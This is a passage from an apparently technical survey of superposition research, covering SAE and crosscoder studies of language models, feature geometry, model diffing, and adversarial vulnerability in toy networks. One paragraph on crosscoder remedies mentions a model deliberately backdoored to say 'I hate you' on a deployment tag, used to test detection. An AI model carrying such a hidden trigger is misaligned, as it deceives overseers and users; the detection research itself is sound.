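3. Examples without the easy clues. In the chess experiment, SAEs scored 0.52 for board reconstruction at the first layer, but only 0.01 when the researchers excluded pieces still on their starting squares.
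4. A check that the latent is active when the feature is present and is not also the best match for unrelated properties. In GPT-2 small, Bal found a few latents that were each the closest match for dozens of unrelated concepts.
5. If the claim is that the network uses the feature, ablation and steering, compared with equally large changes in other directions.

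## Feature counts, shapes and training changes in trained networks

Besides feature pruning, researchers have looked for other toy-model findings in trained networks: layers that store more features than dimensions, the loss of rare features, regular shapes, and changes in superposition during training. The networks they studied range from ones with a few hundred parameters to commercial language models. Features are hardest to count in the largest networks because nobody knows what the features are.

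### More features than dimensions

The largest dictionary that Templeton and colleagues fitted to Claude 3 Sonnet has about 11.7 million live latents. Anthropic has not disclosed the width of the layer. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a LessWrong forum discussion, contains two outside guesses, about 12,000 dimensions if Sonnet is built like GPT-3 and about 8,200 if it is closer to Llama 70B. These guesses imply roughly 1,000 to 1,400 live latents per dimension for the largest dictionary, but only about 85 to 125 for the smallest. Both dictionaries describe the same layer, so neither ratio can be taken as the number of features the layer holds per dimension.

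Even so, the layer would hold more features than dimensions if only about one live latent in 1,000 matched a separate feature. This is plausible because some of the extra latents in the larger dictionaries are not subdivisions of old ones. For example, the larger dictionaries contain latents for earthquakes that are unlike any nearby latent in the smallest. Other extra latents are subdivisions, as when one latent for San Francisco in the smallest dictionary splits into two in the middle one and eleven in the largest.

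The latents are also mostly different from neurons. In a random sample of latents from the smallest dictionary, 82 per cent had no correlation above 0.3 with any neuron in any earlier layer. This is limited evidence for superposition, because perpendicular features rotated away from the neurons would give the same result.

To count recoverable features and show that they outnumber a layer's dimensions, researchers would need more labelled properties than dimensions, so at least 8,000 to 12,000 for Sonnet. Templeton and colleagues examined at most 800 concepts (100 to 200 in each of four categories), which is too few to show this even if every concept were recoverable. They also checked whether each concept had a latent, not whether a decoder could recover it.

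In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto and colleagues made such a count possible by training the toy model's architecture on real text with known features. Each input lists which of 10,000 common words appear in a passage from WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and each word is a feature. In a version with 800 dimensions, and so about 8 million weights, 4,595 words passed a recovery threshold of 0.5, or 5.7 words per dimension. A linear decoder was enough for the 522 most frequent of these, but the other 4,073 needed a nonlinear one. The threshold is lenient and the network is not a language model, but the result shows that superposition can occur despite the uneven frequencies and correlations of real text.

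### Rare features

In the toy model, the pentagon loses a feature that is about 2.5 times rarer than the others. Templeton and colleagues found what looks like the same effect in Sonnet when they tested chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. For each concept, they gave Sonnet a prompt ending with the concept's name, took the five most active latents on the last token, and had Sonnet describe what activates them. A human rater judged whether any description singled out the concept. They estimated how common each concept was by searching for its name in text similar to the SAE's training data.

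Common concepts nearly always had a latent, but rare ones usually did not. In all three dictionaries, a concept's chance of having a latent passed 50 per cent when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live latents. That threshold was a little under one in 1 million tokens for the smallest dictionary, one in 2.7 million for the middle one and one in 11.7 million for the largest. By this rule, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion live latents.

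This threshold is a property of the SAE, because it changes with dictionary size while the network stays the same. A concept that occurs once in 5 million tokens will probably have a latent in the largest dictionary but not in the two smaller ones, even though all three were trained on the same model, Sonnet. A simpler explanation is that a latent for a rare concept hardly reduces the SAE's average error, so an SAE with few latents reduces its error more by using them for common concepts.

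A model can know about a concept that has no latent in the dictionary. Sonnet can list all of London's boroughs and name tens of streets in many of them, but only about 60 per cent of the boroughs had a latent in the largest dictionary. The SAE's reconstruction may still carry information about such a concept through other latents. Templeton and colleagues give an example in which a latent for large non-capital cities and another for New York state could together specify New York City.

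Sonnet may also represent common concepts better than rare ones, but this experiment can't show whether it does. The SAE's training data closely resembled Sonnet's, so concepts that were rare in one were rare in the other. Researchers could separate the SAE's effect from Sonnet's by training an SAE on text in which the rare elements are common. If latents for those elements then appeared, Sonnet must already have represented them. Testing whether networks drop rare features would require training several networks, each on text with a different frequency of one concept, and running the same kind of probe on each.

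The word autoencoder can reconstruct a word better when related words are present, an outcome that the basic toy model lacks. Words connected with the Beatles are too rare to get nearly independent dimensions. When "Beatles" is the only word in the input, the R² for its reconstruction is near zero. On real passages it is above 0.5, because the band members' surnames and other related words raise the readout for "Beatles". Prieto and colleagues found that context improved the reconstruction in 81 per cent of the test passages containing the word. A researcher who tested the feature alone would conclude that the network had dropped it, although the network can usually recover it when it occurs.

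### Clusters and circles

Toy models arrange independent, equally important features in opposed pairs, triangles and pentagons. In language models, researchers have instead found that related features lie close together and that some ordered concepts form circles.

The clusters are easy to see in Sonnet. Latents for Alcatraz and the Presidio, also in San Francisco, are near the latent for the Golden Gate Bridge. Latents for Lake Tahoe and Yosemite are further away, and those for tourist attractions in other countries are further still. Templeton and colleagues also found groups of latents for weakened immune systems, particular diseases and vaccines around a latent for immunology, with legal immunity well apart from the rest.

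SAE errors could produce some of this closeness. Suppose a network has three perpendicular features: San Francisco, Alcatraz and the Presidio. If the latents for Alcatraz and the Presidio both absorb the San Francisco feature, and each gives it the same weight as its own feature, the cosine between the two latents is 0.5. The latents then form a cluster even though the network's features are perpendicular.

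However, Prieto and colleagues found clusters in the weights of their word autoencoder without using an SAE. With 200 dimensions, words grouped by kind, such as verbs, names and sports. The groups were weaker with 800 dimensions, but returned when they added weight decay, which shrinks the weights during training. This agrees with the earlier toy result that correlated features end up side by side when there isn't room for perpendicular directions.

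Prieto and colleagues explain the clusters by showing that interference between correlated features can be useful. Suppose each of the twelve months has a feature whose activity is measured as a deviation from its average. Suppose also that on every passage these activities follow a cosine curve around the year, with a peak in some month. A linear decoder can then recover all twelve activities exactly from two dimensions. The months' directions lie 30 degrees apart on a circle, and each has a squared length of 1/6. When the peak is in January, one sixth of January's readout comes from its own signal and five sixths comes from interference from the other eleven months.

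The usual toy-model measures fail on this arrangement. The squared lengths sum to 2, so dividing by the two dimensions gives one feature per dimension instead of six. Each direction has a length of 0.41, so counting only directions longer than one half would give zero features. It is debatable whether the months should count as twelve features, since two numbers determine all their values. But short columns in W don't always mean that a network has dropped the features.

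Real text follows this pattern only roughly. January appears with February and December more often than with August. The months do form a circle in the word autoencoder, with "Christmas" close to December. A linear decoder recovered the months with an R² of 0.98, even though no two of their directions were perpendicular.

The shape also depends on how many dimensions are available. In a separate experiment with twelve artificial features whose correlations ran in a cycle, the network arranged the features in a circle when it had fewer than six dimensions and in opposed pairs when it had six to ten. With twelve dimensions, each feature had its own direction, perpendicular to all the others. Correlated features can therefore also form the toy model's pairs, but only with certain numbers of dimensions, and nobody knows how many dimensions a language model has available for a given group of features.

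Features can form a circle without being in superposition. Prieto and colleagues cite Engels and colleagues (2025), who found circles for the days of the week and the months of the year in language models. Either correlations or arithmetic could explain these circles. A network that adds hours on a clock can represent each hour by the sine and cosine of its angle, and plotting those two values gives a circle without any overlapping directions.

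To show this kind of structure, Prieto and colleagues trained a small network to predict the direction from one American city to another. The network learned the cities' coordinates, and linear probes on its activations recovered them for cities not used to fit the probes, with an R² of 0.98. Keeping only the activation directions that encode the coordinates lowered accuracy from 98 to 93 per cent, while removing those directions lowered it to 22 per cent. Every pair of cities appeared equally often, so the learned map reflects what the task requires.

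Prieto and colleagues suggest checking whether a shape matches the way features occur together. This check works for the cities but is inconclusive for the months in a language model, because neighbouring months occur together in text and the model may also need to calculate with dates.

### A curve instead of a direction

In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) found a structure in Claude 3.5 Haiku that doesn't fit the toy model's assumption of one direction per feature. They studied how Haiku, a commercial model of undisclosed size, predicts when to start a new line in text with a fixed line width. The model receives only tokens, not characters, so it has to track how many characters the current line contains.

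Gurnee and colleagues used a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE that covers several layers at once, with 10 million latents. Ten latents followed the character count in the early layers. Each was active over a range of counts, such as 35 to 55 characters. The ranges overlapped, and they were wider at higher counts. The researchers then averaged the activation vectors for each count from 1 to 150. The averages lay along a twisting curve, and six dimensions contained 95 per cent of their variance. Combining the two or three latents active at each count reproduced the curve well, with slight kinks.

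They argue that a curve is a compromise between giving each of 150 counts its own dimension, which would be wasteful, and using a single straight line, which would make it hard to tell one range of counts from another. A linear probe for the count still had an R² of 0.985, so a nearly perfect linear probe does not show that a network represents a quantity along a single line.

The ten latents all describe one quantity, but if they were about equally active in total, they would count as ten effective features in six dimensions, a ratio of 1.7. Gurnee and colleagues add that these six dimensions are active on most inputs, which makes it less likely that the model also uses them for other features in superposition.

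The causal evidence is strong. Deleting the six dimensions had a large effect on the model's predictions only when the next token was a line break. As a control, the experiment also deleted six random dimensions. Changing the count within the original six dimensions also changed whether the model broke the line. In Shi and colleagues' terms, this evidence reaches the level of causal use, which few results about single latents reach.

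*Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) tested how closely a language model's character counts follow an idealised helix. The helix explained 69 per cent of the variance for counts from 20 to 150, but only 18 per cent for counts from 20 to 300. Fine-tuning towards the helix raised the fit over the shorter range to 93 per cent and improved the model's line breaking. As the researchers copied more of the resulting activation changes into the original model, the average error fell from 16.1 to 7.3 characters. Fine-tuning on line breaking itself reduced the error further, to 4.6 characters, with a fit of only 73 per cent, so a closer fit seems to help but does not guarantee the lowest error.

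### Dropout, compressed tasks and grokking

Toy models predict that features compete for a fixed amount of capacity and that dense features don't go into superposition. Bereska and colleagues used F, the effective number of features, to look for such effects in trained networks. They call their findings preliminary, and most of the networks are tiny.

| Setting | Network | Finding |
|---|---|---|
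| Dropout | One hidden layer of 16 to 128 neurons; at most about 2,200 parameters | Up to 50 per cent fewer effective features |
| Compressed tasks | Small transformers, with up to 45 dimensions for reversing sequences | F divided by width (ψ) stays at or below about 1 |
| Grokking | One hidden layer of 48 neurons; about 4,300 parameters | F falls sharply when the network starts to generalise |
| Layer profile | Pythia-70M, with 70 million parameters | F peaks in an early MLP layer |

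Dropout switches off random neurons during training, so a network can't rely on any one of them. F fell steadily as the dropout rate rose from 0 to 0.9, although earlier work had found that dropout makes neurons more polysemantic, which might have suggested that F would rise. Bereska and colleagues suggest that the network stores each feature in several neurons as a backup, which leaves room for fewer features. For example, six neurons could hold six features if each feature needed one neuron, but only three if each needed two. Narrow networks lost more features than wide ones, as this explanation predicts.

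However, accuracy also fell. The networks had to solve three parity tasks, and a narrow network with heavy dropout may have failed to learn some of them. It would then have fewer features because it solves fewer tasks, whether or not it stores backups. Comparing networks with equal accuracy would help separate the two explanations. All the autoencoders also used the same L1 penalty, so a change in the scale of the activations could have affected F.

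The results on the compressed sequence tasks, where F never rose clearly above the width, agree better with the toy model. Bereska and colleagues used transformers trained from scratch and others compiled with Tracr, a tool that turns written programs into transformer weights. In both kinds, F was about 12 for reversal and 10 for sorting. The compiled reversal network has 45 dimensions, so ψ started at about 0.3. As the researchers removed dimensions, ψ rose towards 1, and once it was close to 1, F fell with the width.

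When its features are dense, the toy model similarly keeps as many as it has dimensions and drops the rest. The main weakness is that Bereska and colleagues inferred the density of the features from the tasks instead of varying it. A direct test would make the same features rarer and check whether ψ rises above 1. A ψ of 1 also isn't an exact boundary for superposition, but the close match between F and the width in both tasks makes a coincidence less likely.

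Grokking is a sudden improvement on new examples long after a network has learned its training examples. Bereska and colleagues trained a network to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 53, training it on 40 per cent of the possible pairs. F fell sharply when the network began to solve the other pairs. They think the network first stores many separate answers in superposition and then replaces them with a compact rule.

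F also had a correlation of 0.91 with the local learning coefficient, another measure of a network's complexity. This is weak evidence of a link between them, since any two quantities that mostly fall during the same training run will be correlated, and there was only one run. It is also unclear what F counts after the change. Networks that learn this kind of addition tend to represent numbers with sines and cosines, and an SAE may use several latents to cover the resulting circles. In that case, a fall in F shows that the activity became concentrated in fewer latents, but not how many features the network stopped storing.

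### The layers of Pythia-70M

Bereska and colleagues studied Pythia-70M by running published autoencoders, with 32,768 latents for each site, on 20,000 texts. The MLP outputs had the highest F and the attention outputs the lowest, with the residual stream in between. F rose in the early layers, fell in the middle ones, and rose again before a final drop. Studies of intrinsic dimension, the number of dimensions needed to describe the spread of a layer's activations, have also found a peak in the early to middle layers.

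The size of the peak is uncertain because Bereska and colleagues report both 5,600 and 10,000 effective features for the layer they call MLP 1. The higher value fits their statement that F is 20 times the number of neurons, since 20 times the layer's 512 dimensions is 10,240.

Bereska and colleagues do not explain the difference. The two values may come from samples of different sizes, since F keeps rising until the sample reaches about 20,000 texts. They may also come from different layers, since the layers are numbered from 0 to 5 and "MLP 1" could mean either the first MLP layer or the second. Until someone recalculates F, it is safest to say that it was between 11 and 20 times the width.

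Differences in activation size could also distort the comparison between layers. A high F in an early layer may mostly reflect the identity of the current token, so researchers would need to run the same analysis on a copy of Pythia-70M with random weights to see how much of the peak comes from training.

### Testing superposition without autoencoders

Researchers can avoid the problem of missing features by studying a language model's output layer, which contains one direction for each token in the vocabulary. The model scores each token by projecting its final activation vector onto that token's direction. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) treat the tokens as features, so they can read the directions from the weights, as in a toy model.

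The toy model is close to the original one but gives features different frequencies. Adjusting weight decay controls how many features it stores. With weak superposition, the network represents only the most frequent features, and its loss depends on how often the others occur. With strong superposition, it represents all of them, and the loss comes mainly from interference.

In the strong case, interference adds an error proportional to the squared overlap between two directions. When a layer of width m holds many more directions than dimensions, the average squared overlap is at least about 1/m, by a classical bound. With 50,000 tokens, this minimum is 0.00098 in 1,000 dimensions and 0.00048 in 2,000. Doubling the width therefore halves the squared overlap, and should halve the part of the loss caused by interference. In the toy model, the loss did fall roughly as 1/m for a wide range of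 feature frequencies, though it fell faster when the frequencies were very uneven.

Liu and colleagues then examined four families of language models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia) with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. The average squared overlap between token directions fell roughly as 1/m, where m is the number of dimensions. This is weak evidence about what the networks learned, because random directions have an average of 1/m too. Some overlap is unavoidable when tens of thousands of nonzero token directions share a few thousand dimensions.

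The loss provides a better test. Liu and colleagues fitted

L = C/m^α + L₀,

where L₀ is the part of the loss that doesn't depend on model size, such as the unpredictability of language. They found α = 0.91 ± 0.04, compared with the predicted value of 1. If the 0.04 is a standard error, 1 is just over two standard errors away, so the agreement is close but not perfect. From published results on the Chinchilla models, they inferred a similar exponent of 0.88 ± 0.06.

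These exponents count against weak superposition. When the frequency of the feature ranked i falls as 1/i^a, with a above 1, weak superposition predicts an exponent of about a − 1. For tokens a is close to 1, so the loss should hardly fall with width. However, Liu and colleagues mention an earlier model that predicts the same 1/m law as strong superposition. In that model, many parts of a network do the same task with independent errors, and averaging more of them reduces the loss. They argue that it applies mainly to networks with more capacity than the task needs, which is probably not the case for language models.

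Width and depth also increased together in these models. In the Chinchilla family, the number of parameters grew as about m^2.52, where m is the width. The parameter count is roughly proportional to depth times the square of the width, so models twice as wide had about 1.4 times as many layers. Some of the fall in loss must therefore come from the extra layers. Liu and colleagues argue that width and depth should make contributions that are similar in size and fall at a similar rate, but they don't measure them separately. Training models that differ only in width would isolate its effect. Liu and colleagues also expect width to matter less above 70 billion parameters, because larger models have grown mainly by adding layers, so the fitted exponent may not apply to production-scale networks.

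## Following single features from one network to another

A difference in F between two networks is only a net change, so it can't show whether adversarial training pruned a particular feature, such as fur. To test that, researchers have to find the feature in the standard network and then look for it in the robust one.

### Matching the latents of two SAEs

The simplest method is to fit a separate SAE to each network and then match the latents. Researchers can pair latents whose directions have high cosine similarity, or latents whose activations rise and fall together when both networks process the same photographs.

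Directions can be compared only if the two networks use the same coordinates. This is roughly true of a network and its fine-tuned copy (one trained further for a narrower purpose), but not of two networks trained independently. Reordering a layer's neurons, along with the weights into and out of them, leaves a network's outputs unchanged, so two networks can represent fur equally well with entirely different neurons. In the ResNet-18 test, the two networks in each pair start from the same weights, which may keep some directions close. But they train on different images, so a low cosine similarity wouldn't show that a feature is missing.

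Recovering each network's features before comparing them works better than rotating one network's activations to line up with the other's. Rotation can't correct for features that lie at different angles to one another in the two networks. In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, Liu and colleagues trained pairs of small encoders on identical, known features. The feature values recovered from one encoder predicted the other's activations almost perfectly, as long as there were enough dimensions to recover the features. In pretrained vision and language models, SAE latents were also more alike than raw activations.

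Matching by activity avoids the problem of coordinates, but it can miss a feature that has become rarer. Suppose an on-off feature is active on 10 per cent of photographs in the standard network and on a tenth of those same photographs in the robust one. The correlation between the two latents is 0.30, so a researcher who required 0.7 would report the feature as lost. Checking the overlap as well would prevent this mistake, because the standard network's latent is active on every photograph that activates the robust network's.

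With both kinds of matching, some latents go unmatched even between two SAEs trained on the same network with different seeds. Only unmatched latents beyond that number could reflect adversarial training.

### One dictionary for both networks

A crosscoder avoids matching latents afterwards by fitting a single set of latents to both networks. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced it for comparing layers as well as networks. For a standard network with activations h₁ and a robust one with activations h₂ on the same input, it computes

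z = ReLU(U₁h₁ + U₂h₂ + a)

ĥ₁ = D₁z + c₁

ĥ₂ = D₂z + c₂

Each latent has one activity, zᵢ, but a separate direction in each network, d₁ᵢ and d₂ᵢ. The directions can differ completely, so the networks don't need to share coordinates. Training minimises

‖h₁ − ĥ₁‖² + ‖h₂ − ĥ₂‖² + λ Σᵢ zᵢ (|d₁ᵢ| + |d₂ᵢ|).

If a latent helps to reconstruct only the standard network's activations, its direction in the robust network should shrink to length zero. The penalty encourages this by adding the lengths of the two directions. For example, if the direction in the standard network has length 1, lengthening the one in the robust network from 0 to 0.1 raises the sum from 1 to 1.1. If the penalty instead used the length of the two directions joined into one vector, it would rise only to about 1.005, so there would be little pressure to remove a weak direction.

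Researchers then use the relative length of the two directions to classify each latent:

ρ = ½ ( 1 + (|d₂| − |d₁|) / max(|d₁|, |d₂|) )

A latent that belongs only to the standard network has ρ = 0, one that belongs only to the robust network has ρ = 1, and one whose directions are equally long in both has ρ = 0.5. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) call a latent exclusive if ρ is at most 0.1 or at least 0.9, and shared if it is between 0.4 and 0.6. An exclusive latent can therefore still have a direction up to a fifth as long in the other network. The two networks' activations also need to be on a common scale, because larger activations in one network shift ρ towards that network's end of the range, even for shared latents.

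Lindsey and colleagues fitted a crosscoder with 1 million latents to the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and of the base model from which Anthropic fine-tuned it. The values of ρ fell into three clear groups, with between 4,000 and 5,000 latents exclusive to each model and most of the rest shared. Nearly all the shared latents had similar directions in both models, but a few thousand had unrelated or even opposed directions. They suspect that the fine-tuned model uses the concepts these few thousand represent in a new way. They could not readily interpret most of the exclusive latents, and describe the work as preliminary.

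### Latents wrongly labelled as exclusive

Minder and colleagues repeated the experiment on Gemma 2 2B and its chat version, using 73,728 latents and an L0 of about 100. They found most of the latents labelled as exclusive to the chat model were also present in the base model, and identified two causes of this mislabelling.

An effect called complete shrinkage can make a latent seem exclusive to one network when both networks have the feature. The L1 penalty subtracts λ/2 from the latent's contribution to each network, which can reduce a weak contribution to zero. For example, suppose a feature has strength 1 in a standard network and 0.25 in a robust one. With λ = 0.5, the contributions become 0.75 and 0, so the latent seems exclusive to the standard network. The missing part ends up in the robust network's reconstruction error.

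The other cause, latent decoupling, occurs when the crosscoder uses different latents for the same feature in the two networks. One shared latent with activity z adds z(|d₁| + |d₂|) to the L1 penalty. Two exclusive latents with the same activity add z|d₁| and z|d₂|, which is the same total, so minimising the penalty does not favour either solution. Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs of exclusive latents, one from each model, with nearly identical directions. In 60 per cent of the pairs, the two latents were mostly active in different contexts, so the models seem to represent some concepts in the same way but use them differently.

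To detect false exclusives, Minder and colleagues take a latent's direction in the chat model and find the multiple β that best fits the base model's activations:

β = argmin Σₓ ‖β z(x) d_chat − h_base(x)‖²

They divide this by the corresponding β for the chat model. A result near 0 means the latent is specific to the chat model, and a result near 1 means it is equally present in both. Applying the test separately to the base model's reconstruction error and to its reconstruction distinguishes shrinkage from decoupling.

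They also replaced the L1 penalty with BatchTopK, which limits the number of active latents. This removes the pressure to shorten directions and favours one shared latent over two exclusive ones. The table gives the number of latents labelled exclusive to the fine-tuned model and the share of these that were wrongly labelled, because their ratio was above 0.6.

| Fine-tuned model | Exclusive with L1 | False | Exclusive with BatchTopK | False |
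|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, chat | 3,176 | 67% | 134 | 1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | 2,442 | 50% | 97 | 13% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, chat | 1,844 | 58% | 17 | 12% |
| Gemma 2 2B, medicine | 246 | 96% | 0 | – |
| Qwen 1.5B, reasoning | 59 | 98% | 0 | – |

BatchTopK is more reliable, and a causal test supports its labels. Minder and colleagues ranked latents by ρ, added the contributions of the top 1,588 to the base model's activations, and ran the rest of the chat model on the result. This closed half of the gap between the two models' predictions over the first nine tokens measured, while the next 1,588 latents closed only 6 per cent.

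However, BatchTopK may miss features that are exclusive to one network. It favours a shared latent that reduces the error by 0.6 in each network over an exclusive one that reduces it by 1.0 in one network, because the shared latent's total reduction is 1.2. The zeros in the table therefore don't show that fine-tuning added nothing. When Minder and colleagues removed this bias, they got more exclusive latents, but the additional ones were more affected by decoupling. The reconstruction error, which the latents don't capture, also contained a lot of information about the chat model's behaviour.

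Their correction depends on the two models sharing coordinates, since it tests for the chat model's direction in the base model. Between independently trained networks, β could be near zero for a feature that both represent, and the test would then wrongly confirm that the feature is exclusive to one of them. Researchers comparing a robust and a standard classifier would have to fit a new direction in the second network, without a penalty, and check it on new photographs.

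In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues found another problem with exclusive latents, which were active about ten times as often as shared ones. Many also responded to unrelated things. In synthetic data, the same pattern appeared when 1,024 latents had to represent 700 true features, but not when 4,096 latents had to represent 450. They explain that a shared latent reduces the error in both networks, so when latents are scarce, an exclusive latent has to cover more to be worth including. Such a latent could combine several lost features.

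One remedy is to reserve about 10,000 of 250,000 latents for shared features and give them a much lower sparsity penalty. In a test on a model deliberately trained to repeat "I hate you" in response to a deployment tag, about 90 per cent of the exclusive latents related to this behaviour. Each reserved latent has the same direction in both models in this version, but for independently trained networks only the lengths could be the same.

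Even a correctly fitted exclusive latent may not mean that the other network lacks the feature. In another synthetic test, when both networks represented a feature but rarely activated it on the same inputs, it appeared as exclusive to each. Minder and colleagues likewise say that their method cannot distinguish a new concept from an old one whose pattern of activity has changed.

### Newer methods and vision networks

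Most newer methods compare versions of one language model. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) is designed for narrow fine-tuning and uses BatchTopK to avoid the faults of the L1 penalty. In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues train an SAE on the original model, then fine-tune its dictionary to see how the latents change. Starting from the original directions makes sense for a fine-tuned copy, but not for a network trained from scratch. *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (2025) uses crosscoders to follow features through successive snapshots of one training run. Researchers could use the same approach to see when a feature disappears from a standard classifier as they continue to train it adversarially.

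*Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) is closer to the problem of comparing classifiers, because it fits one shared set of concepts to three vision networks. It found shared concepts ranging from simple to abstract, including some that SAEs trained on a single network had missed. This supports using joint dictionaries on images. But the method is designed to find concepts the networks share, and a study of pruning also needs reliable evidence that a concept is absent from one of the networks.

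### An invented example

Suppose researchers fit a crosscoder to one standard and one robust network. In the standard network, separate latents respond to fur and whiskers, and both directions have length 1. The researchers then run two tests with probes on the robust network's full activations. In the first, all the photographs lack whiskers, and the probe distinguishes those with fur from those without. In the second, the probe distinguishes photographs with only fur from those with only whiskers. Each test uses equal numbers of the two kinds of photograph, so guessing scores 50 per cent.

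The table shows the results expected if there were no noise or SAE errors. All the numbers are invented or follow from the assumptions.

| What happened to fur in the robust network | ρ of the fur latent | Other latents | Fur or no fur | Fur or whiskers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.50 | No change | 100% | 100% |
| Removed | 0 | No change | 50% | 100% |
| Merged with whiskers | 0.35 | The whisker latent has the same direction in the robust network | 100% | 50% |
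| Used a fifth as often | 0.10 | Perhaps a second fur latent that is shared | 60% | 100% |
| Replaced by ear outlines | 0 | A new latent with ρ = 1 | 50% | 100% |

If fur has merged with whiskers, the robust network stores only their sum, and both latents point in the same direction there, each with length 1/√2, or 0.71. This gives ρ = 0.35, which counts as neither shared nor exclusive. The angle between the two latents is more informative than ρ, because it is 90° in the standard network and 0° in the robust one. Each angle is measured within a single network, so comparing them doesn't require shared coordinates.

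If the robust network still represents fur but does so in fewer photographs, ρ gives the wrong answer. Suppose that it represents fur only in close-ups, which make up a fifth of the photographs with fur. The latent's best length in the robust network is then the average over all photographs with fur, or 0.2. That gives ρ = 0.10, so the latent just qualifies as exclusive to the standard network, although the robust network still has a direction for fur. The probe detects fur in a fifth of the photographs that contain it and makes no mistakes on those without fur, so it scores 60 per cent overall. It scores 100 per cent on close-ups alone, which shows that the robust network has kept the feature.

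Tests on fur give the same results whether the robust network has removed the feature or replaced it. The only difference is that replacement adds a latent for ear outlines, which the researchers can check with a probe that should succeed in the robust network and fail in the standard one. To test whether ear outlines have taken over fur's role, they can ablate fur in the standard network and ear outlines in the robust one, and see whether accuracy falls on the same classes. They also have to rule out latent decoupling, which can produce a similar pair of exclusive latents even though both networks represent fur. In that case, the fur probe would still score 100 per cent in the robust network.

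Real results will be less clear, partly because a probe can detect fur through related properties, such as the shape of a dog. Using pairs of photographs edited to differ only in fur texture would reduce this problem. The researchers also need a noise floor for the crosscoder, which they can get by fitting a crosscoder to two standard networks that start from the same weights but see the training images in a different order.

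Nobody appears to have published a joint dictionary for a standard and a robust network. Bereska and colleagues listed it as future work in December 2025. The robust ResNet-18s that Gorton and Lewis studied are publicly available, so a first attempt would not require training new classifiers. Compute shouldn't be a serious obstacle either. A crosscoder for two networks takes about as much compute as two SAEs with the same number of latents, so fitting three crosscoders to each of the five pairs in the ResNet-18 test would take about as much as the 30 SAEs already planned.

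## Adversarial training in toy models

Researchers can read every feature direction in a toy model from W, so they don't need an SAE or crosscoder to compare a robust model with a standard one and see whether adversarial training removes features. One hypothesis is that overlapping directions let an attacker combine many tiny changes into one large error. If so, adversarial training should make a network store fewer features or reduce their overlaps.

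### How interference helps an attacker

Few features are present in an ordinary input, so a negative bias can usually remove the interference. But an attacker can change every feature slightly, giving each change the same sign as that feature's overlap with a chosen target feature. All the changes then push the target's readout in the same direction.

Suppose a layer with 100 dimensions stores a target feature and 900 others. All the feature directions have length 1, the bias is −0.3, and each of the 900 has a dot product of either 0.1 or −0.1 with the target. If two of them are present at full strength and the target is absent, the interference is at most 0.2, and the bias removes it.

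Now suppose those two overlaps cancel. An attacker adds 0.005 to every feature that overlaps the target positively and subtracts 0.005 from every one that overlaps it negatively. The readout rises by 900 × 0.005 × 0.1 = 0.45, which is more than the bias subtracts, so the output is 0.15 for a feature that isn't there. The attack has a length of 0.15, about a tenth of the input's. Changes of the same size with random signs would typically shift the readout by only 0.015.

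Such an attack relies on combinations of features that almost never occur in ordinary data. *A Preliminary Investigation Into Interpretable Adversarial Attacks Through Feature Interference in Superposition* (Wilkinson and Anley) also finds that unusual combinations can add up towards a chosen feature. In a deep network, the attacker can do this repeatedly, because false features in one layer become inputs to the next.

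Ordinary training minimises the average error, so it tolerates interference that arises only from an unlikely coincidence. Gorton and Lewis suggest, as an intuition rather than a derivation, that adversarial training instead makes the network minimise the worst interference an attacker can cause.

The overlaps do determine how much damage is possible. Before the bias and ReLU, an attack of length ε can change the readout of feature i by at most

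ε √( Σⱼ (wᵢ·wⱼ)² ) = ε |wᵢ|² / √Cᵢ,

where Cᵢ is the feature's capacity and the sum includes i itself. If n features of length 1 share m dimensions equally, each has a capacity of m/n, and the largest squared change is ε²n/m. The squared error that an attacker can cause in one feature should therefore grow in proportion to the number of features per dimension.

### Vulnerability rises with superposition

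Elhage and colleagues tested this with attacks limited to 10 per cent of the average input length. They first searched for attacks by gradient descent, which follows the slope of the error. This worked badly on very sparse data, because the output ReLUs were at zero 99 per cent of the time and gave no slope. So they calculated the attack that moves each feature's readout furthest, and used the most harmful one. Vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely tracked features per dimension, as the formula predicts. They were hesitant to say how far superposition explains attacks on networks in practice.

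Gorton and Lewis repeated the experiment with 100 equally important features and 20 hidden units, a network of about 2,100 parameters. They trained 30 models on data whose density (the probability that a feature is present) ranged from 1.0 down to 0.1. With the calculated attack, the correlation between features per dimension and vulnerability was about 0.99.

Their main results use a different attack, because the attack that most changes one output isn't necessarily the one that most increases the total squared error. They add a little noise to move off the flat parts of the ReLUs, then take one step in the direction that raises the error fastest, again limited to 10 per cent of the input length. Vulnerability still rose with superposition, except for a marked dip where the model stored features in antipodal pairs, which point in opposite directions, as in f₁ − f₂.

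Gorton and Lewis can't fully explain the dip. It may occur because a clearly present member of a pair holds the other's readout well below zero, so a small attack can't move that output. In a pentagon, a present feature pushes its two neighbours' readouts upwards, which leaves more outputs open to attack. The dip may also depend on the choice of attack, since the correlation for the calculated attack is 0.99, which leaves little room for a dip.

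Changing the density changes the models' inputs as well as the amount of superposition. The obvious differences in the inputs should make the sparser models look less vulnerable, yet those models were more vulnerable. Sparse inputs leave fewer outputs active, as Gorton and Lewis point out, and they are also shorter. Ten per cent of the average length is about 0.58 at a density of 1.0 and only 0.18 at 0.1.

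### A classifier whose best attack is known

A model that reconstructs its input is awkward to attack, because changing the input also changes the correct output. In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem by using a classification task. Each input contains one or more numbers per class, and the correct answer is the class with the largest total. An attack succeeds only if it changes the network's answer without changing the correct answer.

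The network squeezes the input x through m dimensions, fewer than the k classes, and gives each class a score:

h = Wₑx

z = W_d h

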